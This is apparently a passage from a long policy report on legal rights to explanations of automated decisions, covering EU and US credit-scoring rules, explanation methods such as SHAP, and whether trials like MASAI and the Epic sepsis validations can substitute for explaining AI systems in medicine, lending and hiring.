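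A lender that rejects everyone below 700 clearly draws strongly on the score, so the woman with 640 points could ask SCHUFA for an explanation. Her claim would be weaker if a loan officer considered her score alongside her payslips and often approved people with low scores. "Draws strongly" is not defined by a percentage, so cases in between will be hard to predict.

### Three European duties

Two newer EU laws add duties that apply even when a machine does not make the decision alone. They are the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to turn into national law and apply from 20 November 2026, and the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence.

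| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The company that controls the data, which can be a credit bureau | The lender | The organisation that uses the AI system |
| Which decisions | Mainly significant decisions made solely by automated means | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Significant decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, if the person believes they harm her health, safety or rights |
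| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision |
| Start date | May 2018 | 20 November 2026, through national law | 2 August 2026 formally, but probably later in practice |

For a borrower, the directive is the most useful of the three. She can put her questions to the lender whether or not a loan officer was involved. She can also give her point of view and ask for a human review. The directive also limits what lenders may consider. Górski quotes its requirement that they use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". The consumer who asked what their flat had to do with finances could make that a legal argument, because a lender would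 have to show that time at an address is such a circumstance.

The directive would probably not have helped CK. An ordinary phone contract is usually not credit in the legal sense, because the customer pays for the service as she receives it. People in her position still have to rely on the GDPR.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the directive covers the subject. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of European consumer organisations, agrees that the article does not apply where the GDPR right does. Article 86 is likely to matter more in hiring. If a European employer used a tool to grade applicants and a recruiter then made a real choice, the decision would not be solely automated, but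 it could still be based on the tool's output.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

In July 2026 the EU delayed much of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. It moved the main high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit scoring and hiring. Those rules cover which systems count as high-risk and what their makers and users must do.

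The amendment did not change the date on which Article 86 applies, which is in a different chapter. *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025) gave that date as 2 August 2026, so the right formally exists now. But it concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply, so a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

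In the Act as amended by the European Parliament and Council, another clause creates a larger gap by exempting high-risk systems already in service before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers copies of the same model sold later. Read literally, the clause means a private employer could keep using a hiring tool launched in November 2027 for years without owing rejected applicants an explanation under Article 86. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

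The amendment did give companies more room to look for bias. Companies that use high-risk systems, as well as those that build them, may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards.

### American reason codes

American lenders have had to give reasons for decades, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If the lender refuses her, it must send an adverse-action notice that either states the specific principal reasons or tells her how to request them. The lender cannot give as its reason only that she failed to reach the required score. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles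 her to the score, the main factors that lowered it and the name of the credit bureau, so that she can dispute errors.

The reasons usually come as short standard phrases called reason codes, such as "length of residence". The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to choose them from a points-based score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The lender then gives as reasons the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

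Suppose an American lender used SCHUFA's table and the first method. The averages and the payment-record points in this example are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average of people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Recent card applications | 44 | 80 | 36 |
| Payment record | 230 | 225 | none |

Her letter would list length of residence first and recent card applications second. Both reasons would be true, but they would be ordered by the size of each shortfall rather than by what she can change. Regulation B also does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. She would not learn how long she had to stay at her address, which a counterfactual of the kind the CJEU suggested would include.

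With a points table, the second method is almost the same calculation as SHAP. Models that combine features in more complicated ways have no separate points to compare, so lenders need attribution software, and its settings can change the reason it produces. For example, when SHAP compares the invented lender's refused applicant with the average applicant, it attributes her whole shortfall to her many credit applications. If SHAP instead compares her with a low-income applicant who made just as many applications and passed, the only difference is her high income, and a letter giving that as the reason would be accurate but baffling.

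In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American regulator for consumer lending, issued circulars on complex algorithms. It said that complexity does not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons, and that a lender can't just pick the nearest phrase from a sample form. Both points rest on Regulation B, which requires specific reasons, so the duty would remain even if the circulars were withdrawn.

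Britain has kept the GDPR's right to meaningful information but loosened its limits on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let companies make significant decisions by machine alone in more circumstances, with tighter limits for sensitive data. Companies must give people information about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British courts may consider the CJEU's ruling in CK's case, but it does not bind them.

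### Górski's case against technical explanations

A lender could try to meet its European duties by sending applicants the output of SHAP or a similar method. Górski calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", because they comply with the law on paper without helping the consumer. Developers built these methods to find faults in models. In studies he cites, lawyers who saw the output of LIME, SHAP and a similar tool were unsure how to interpret it, and tax lawyers found it completely unlike the material they normally work with. Those studies did not test borrowers, but there is little reason to expect borrowers to understand the output better.

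Górski bases his alternative on the difference between reaching a decision and justifying it. People expect a judge to give the facts of the case, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them, not a record of her neurons or passing moods. A Polish court that uses an expert can't justify its judgment merely by stating that the expert decided. Górski argues that a bank that buys a credit score should likewise have to give its own reasons. Following European guidelines, it would state which kinds of data it used, why they are relevant, how it built the applicant's profile, and how it used that profile in her case.

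This kind of justification explains why a short time at an address should count against anyone, which SCHUFA's table does not. It also resembles Vredenburgh's normative explanation. But a persuasive justification can have nothing to do with the real cause, like the letter that gave unstable employment as the reason. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, supported by logical rules because their output can include made-up facts. Because such models often omit what changed their own decisions, a lender would need to check each draft against the scoring model.

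The CJEU requires the company to describe what it actually did, which guards against invented reasons. A letter that met both standards would name the facts that actually lowered the score and justify their use. The Berlin data protection authority moved in this direction in 2023, when it fined a bank €300,000 after the bank refused a credit card to a customer with a high regular income and gave only general information about its scoring, with no reasons specific to the customer.

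### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Technical methods might still supply the facts for such a letter. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) compares ten of them with the Act's requirements. Sovrano and colleagues read Article 86 as requiring a short explanation of the individual case that names all the features that mattered and no others, and that stays stable when the case changes slightly. It should also be somewhat resistant to manipulation. They rated each method on each property from 1 to 5, converted the ratings to a scale with a maximum of 1, and averaged the results for faithfulness, robustness and simplicity.

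SHAP came first for Article 86, with 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for simplicity, an average of 0.8. Anchors came second with 0.68. By the same formula, DiCE, a method that searches for counterfactuals, gets about 0.67. It loses most on stability, because repeated runs can return different answers. SHAP therefore ranks above the method the CJEU hinted at, although the court was interpreting another law.

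The ratings are expert judgments, not measurements. ChatGPT produced the first drafts, and Sovrano and colleagues revised every one after reviewing the literature. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the rankings, but that does not show that the ratings are right. SHAP's top rating for missing nothing is doubtful, because it gave the income of the invented lender's applicant a share of zero. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high rank does not guarantee compliance, and they did not test whether an applicant could use any of the explanations.

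### From an explanation to a complaint

BEUC defends the right to an explanation mainly as a way to enforce other rights. A consumer who doesn't know why a company refused her can't tell whether it made an error, treated her unfairly or broke the law, so she has nothing specific to complain about. BEUC also expects companies to avoid discriminatory criteria if they know they may have to reveal them. It wants official guidelines that encourage companies to explain significant decisions unprompted, and that require them to promptly give their reasons if they decline to explain. People would first ask for an explanation, then complain to a regulator if it suggests a violation.

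The request for automatic explanations is reasonable, because few people will use a right they have never heard of. American notices already work largely this way, and the new credit directive requires lenders to tell rejected applicants that the decision involved automated processing and how to contest it. But BEUC expects too much when it hopes that explanations will reveal biased data or poor validation, because the reasons given to one applicant can rarely show either.

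The second step also needs a regulator. Under the AI Act, people can complain to national market surveillance authorities, which countries had to designate by August 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reported in July 2026 that only a limited number of countries had notified the European Commission of their official contact points. Every EU country already has a data protection authority, so a borrower can complain about a credit score by the same route as CK.

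## Whether testing can replace explanation

A data protection authority can confirm that a lender gave the true reasons for refusing a loan and still not know whether the lender's score predicts who repays. Only results can show that. Some philosophers and doctors go further and argue that good results justify relying on a system even if nobody can explain it. They are usually discussing medicine, where trials can measure directly whether patients benefit.

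### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made the case for relying on testing in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still unsure why it helps. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know almost all the relevant causes, but knowledge of disease is patchier, and plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible from women with cancer because they thought this made the disease less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't.

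London concludes that preferring a readable model to a more accurate black box can lead to deaths. He would restrict each system to tasks on which researchers have tested it, compare it with ordinary care in trials, and keep checking it afterwards. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients and can mislead clinicians. In the *JAMA* experiment, heatmaps failed to protect clinicians from a biased model. Ghassemi still sees a use for explanations, which can help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

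The comparison with aspirin is imperfect. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A drug trial therefore stays relevant longer than a software trial.

London also discusses the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. He argues that the model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision it hadn't been validated for. That is right, but validating it for that decision would have meant using it to send some asthma patients home and counting the deaths. The researchers avoided this because they could read its rule about asthma.

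### Reliability as a reason to believe an output

Trials measure how well a system performs overall, but a doctor has to decide whether to believe one output. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that the doctor is justified in believing an output if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. If a program calculates chemotherapy doses, for example, its developers can compare its answers with known solutions and experimental data, and check that the results are not an accident of how they built it. Doctors can also consider the record of earlier systems and the judgment of experts.

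Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanation methods can supply a better reason to trust a black box. A program that explains a black box may itself be too complex to follow, so a doctor would need grounds for trusting the explainer too. This is a good objection to relying on SHAP or a heatmap alone, but a weak one against a short points table. They also write at one point that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for reliability, and Véliz and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim.

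Even a reliable prediction does not determine what a doctor should do. Suppose an algorithm warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. One doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma note that both doctors can believe the prediction and be acting for the baby's safety.

### MASAI: a trial with 105,934 women

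*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read by two radiologists, the standard method, or with AI support. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

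Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The first row of the table comes from an earlier analysis reported in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one.

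| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Screening therefore found more cancers with much less work and no more false alarms.

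The evidence on missed cancers is weaker. The rates work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The true rate with AI could plausibly range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so AI support narrowly met that standard.

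Sensitivity rose mainly because screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European panel thinks the gain is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds and death rates would be a stronger test.

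MASAI supports London's main point because nobody had to understand how the network calculated its scores to find out what happened when radiologists used them. It does not show that explanations are useless, because it did not compare the software with and without explanations.

### The Epic sepsis model

Testing can also expose a bad system without explaining it. Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, built a model to warn staff about sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and found that it performed much worse than Epic had reported. They needed only the model's scores and a record of which patients had developed sepsis.

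Other hospitals ran similar tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total of 922,754 patients. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model scored the first higher 65% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%. Individual results ranged from 47%, which is no better than chance, to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

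Epic then built a second version, which hundreds of American hospitals have installed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found figures between 82% and 92%. That is a large improvement, but results still varied between institutions, and most alerts were false.

A model can rank patients well and still give mostly false alerts if few patients develop sepsis. Security software has the same problem when few network events are attacks. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies judge a model by one result per patient, such as the highest score during the stay. A nurse, however, has to act on the current score without knowing whether it will rise.

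The Epic case supports the reliability argument, but it also shows how easily people can skip the testing. Hospitals commonly install such tools without first checking them on their own patients. The tests showed that the first version performed badly, but they did not by themselves show why, and its developers needed to know why in order to repair it.

### Where test results stop helping

A system can become unreliable when its surroundings change. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly learns to expect severe cancers among people who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may start to overestimate the danger there, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have caused harm. Only a new randomised trial could reveal the mistake, because following up the patients can't show whether a removed tumour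 would have caused harm. But if an explanation showed doctors that the algorithm used postcodes, one who had heard about the closure could question its advice straight away.

Changes in the software are easier to test. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, two radiologists would therefore read more of the examinations that contain cancer. That looks like an improvement, though it does not show how many cancers a screening programme would miss with the new version. Researchers could compare the versions without an explanation of either, and the same approach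 works for a new scanner or a hospital with different patients.

Testing is harder for small groups. If 2% of the women in MASAI belonged to some minority, each half of the trial would include about 1,060 of them and fewer than two interval cancers. That is too few cancers to show, by any statistical method, whether AI support was safe for that group. Reading the model would not show this either, because even a points table that scored the group differently would not reveal whether the difference was correct. Researchers could instead collect stored mammograms from women in the group who are known to have had cancer and count how many the software flags.

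Even very large trials can miss rare errors. Suppose a fault harms one woman in 100,000. The chance that it would affect none of the roughly 53,000 women in one half of the MASAI trial is 59%, and a single case would look like bad luck. In a country that screens two million women a year, the same fault would harm about 20 women annually. A readable model gives engineers a chance to find such a fault before it hurts anyone. Post-hoc explanations help less, because each describes one case, and someone would have to look at a case that revealed the fault.

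A patient may also want to know about her own case rather than the average. Going by MASAI's figures, about three in ten of the women called back for further tests after AI-supported screening had cancer. That is useful to a woman who has just been called back, but it doesn't explain why the software picked out her mammogram. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* cites researchers who say doctors are wary of such software partly because its individual recommendations are unexplained. In screening, though, a biopsy can show whether she has cancer, which matters more to her than how the software read the image.

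Treatment recommendations are different, because no biopsy can show which option suits her values. A program's recommendation of chemotherapy may be based on the assumption that she would accept a great deal of pain to live slightly longer. Véliz and colleagues worry that neither she nor her doctor could discover this assumption. Durán and Jongsma suggest that the software list several treatments with their risks, so that the doctor can explain the treatments instead of the algorithm. That would help, but the order of the list may still depend on the goal the developers set for the program. The developers could disclose that goal without explaining the network's calculations.

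### What the FDA asks

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies a law that exempts some software from medical device rules. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

To meet this condition, FDA recommends that developers state the software's intended users and patients and the inputs it needs. They should describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. The output should show clinicians relevant facts about the patient and anything missing or unexpected. The recommendations are not binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways. Most of this information describes the evidence for the software in general, so a doctor could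 have all of it and still be unable to follow the calculation for one patient.

The FDA does require more in one of its examples. A program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the condition because clinicians cannot tell which facts it used, whether the test data resemble their own patients, or which variables mattered most to the recommendation.

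Software for urgent decisions also fails the condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice, so FDA counts sepsis alarms as devices. Software that analyses medical images is a device under a separate condition, however well its makers explain it. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* notes that the agency relaxed its 2022 transparency recommendations, so that a summary of the method needs only enough detail for the intended user to understand the basis of the advice.

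Under the guidance, software that clinicians cannot check is still allowed but remains under FDA's oversight as a device, while software they can check may be exempt. This comes close to treating explanation and outside scrutiny as alternatives, although device regulation does not always require a trial like MASAI. In August 2026, the agency also asked for comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before they go on sale and how to monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

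### Decisions whose results nobody sees

The reliability argument suits breast screening because researchers eventually learn about most mistakes. In credit, hiring and security, they usually learn about only some.

| Field | What people learn if the system selects someone | What they learn if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Further tests show whether she has cancer | A missed cancer may appear later as an interval cancer |
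| Credit | She repays or defaults | The lender rarely learns whether she would have repaid |
| Hiring | The employer sees how well she works, if it hires her | The employer never sees her work |
| Police face matching | Officers can check who she is | A wanted person may walk past unnoticed |

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of them (5%) default. If 80 of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, their default rate would have been 20%, and the score would be separating good risks from bad. If only 20 would have defaulted, the rate would have been 5% in both groups, and the score would not be separating them. The lender's records would be the same in either case.

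An explanation would not solve this problem, because even someone who read SCHUFA's whole table could not tell whether the people a lender refused would have repaid. The lender could find out by granting small loans to a random 100 of them. About 20 would default in the first case and about five in the second, and in most such samples the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. The lender would lose some money, but it could cap the loss in advance. It could also check whether refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere repaid, though other lenders may have accepted them because of facts that the score left out.

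An employer could similarly interview a random selection of applicants with low grades, without telling the interviewers the grades. This is cheaper than lending money, but the employer would learn only whom the interviewers like, and would have to hire the applicants to find out how well they work. Many employers also hire too few people for any one job to learn much from the results.

How much testing can establish about a security system depends on the system's task. The Metropolitan Police can count false alerts from its facial recognition cameras but not the wanted people the cameras missed. It could estimate that number by adding volunteers to a test watchlist and having them walk past. Systems that look for suspicious patterns in passenger records are much harder to test, because volunteers can't stand in for real terrorists. If one traveller in a million were planning an attack, officers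 who thoroughly investigated 100,000 randomly chosen travellers would have about a 90% chance of finding no attackers. Human reviewers can count the innocent people a system flags, as they did with European passenger records, but they can learn little from that count about how many dangerous people the system misses.

Drug trials also measure the patient's own health, which she wants to improve, and she can usually refuse the treatment. A lender tests whether its score reduces its own losses. The score may do that reliably even if the lender rejects many people who would have repaid, and those people still need to know the reasons before they can correct an error or challenge the rule.

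The same problem arises when a system decides which treatments an insurer will pay for. To find out whether the injections that the Medicare pilot prevented were necessary, someone would have to follow the patients who went without them and compare their pain and health with those of similar patients in states outside the pilot.
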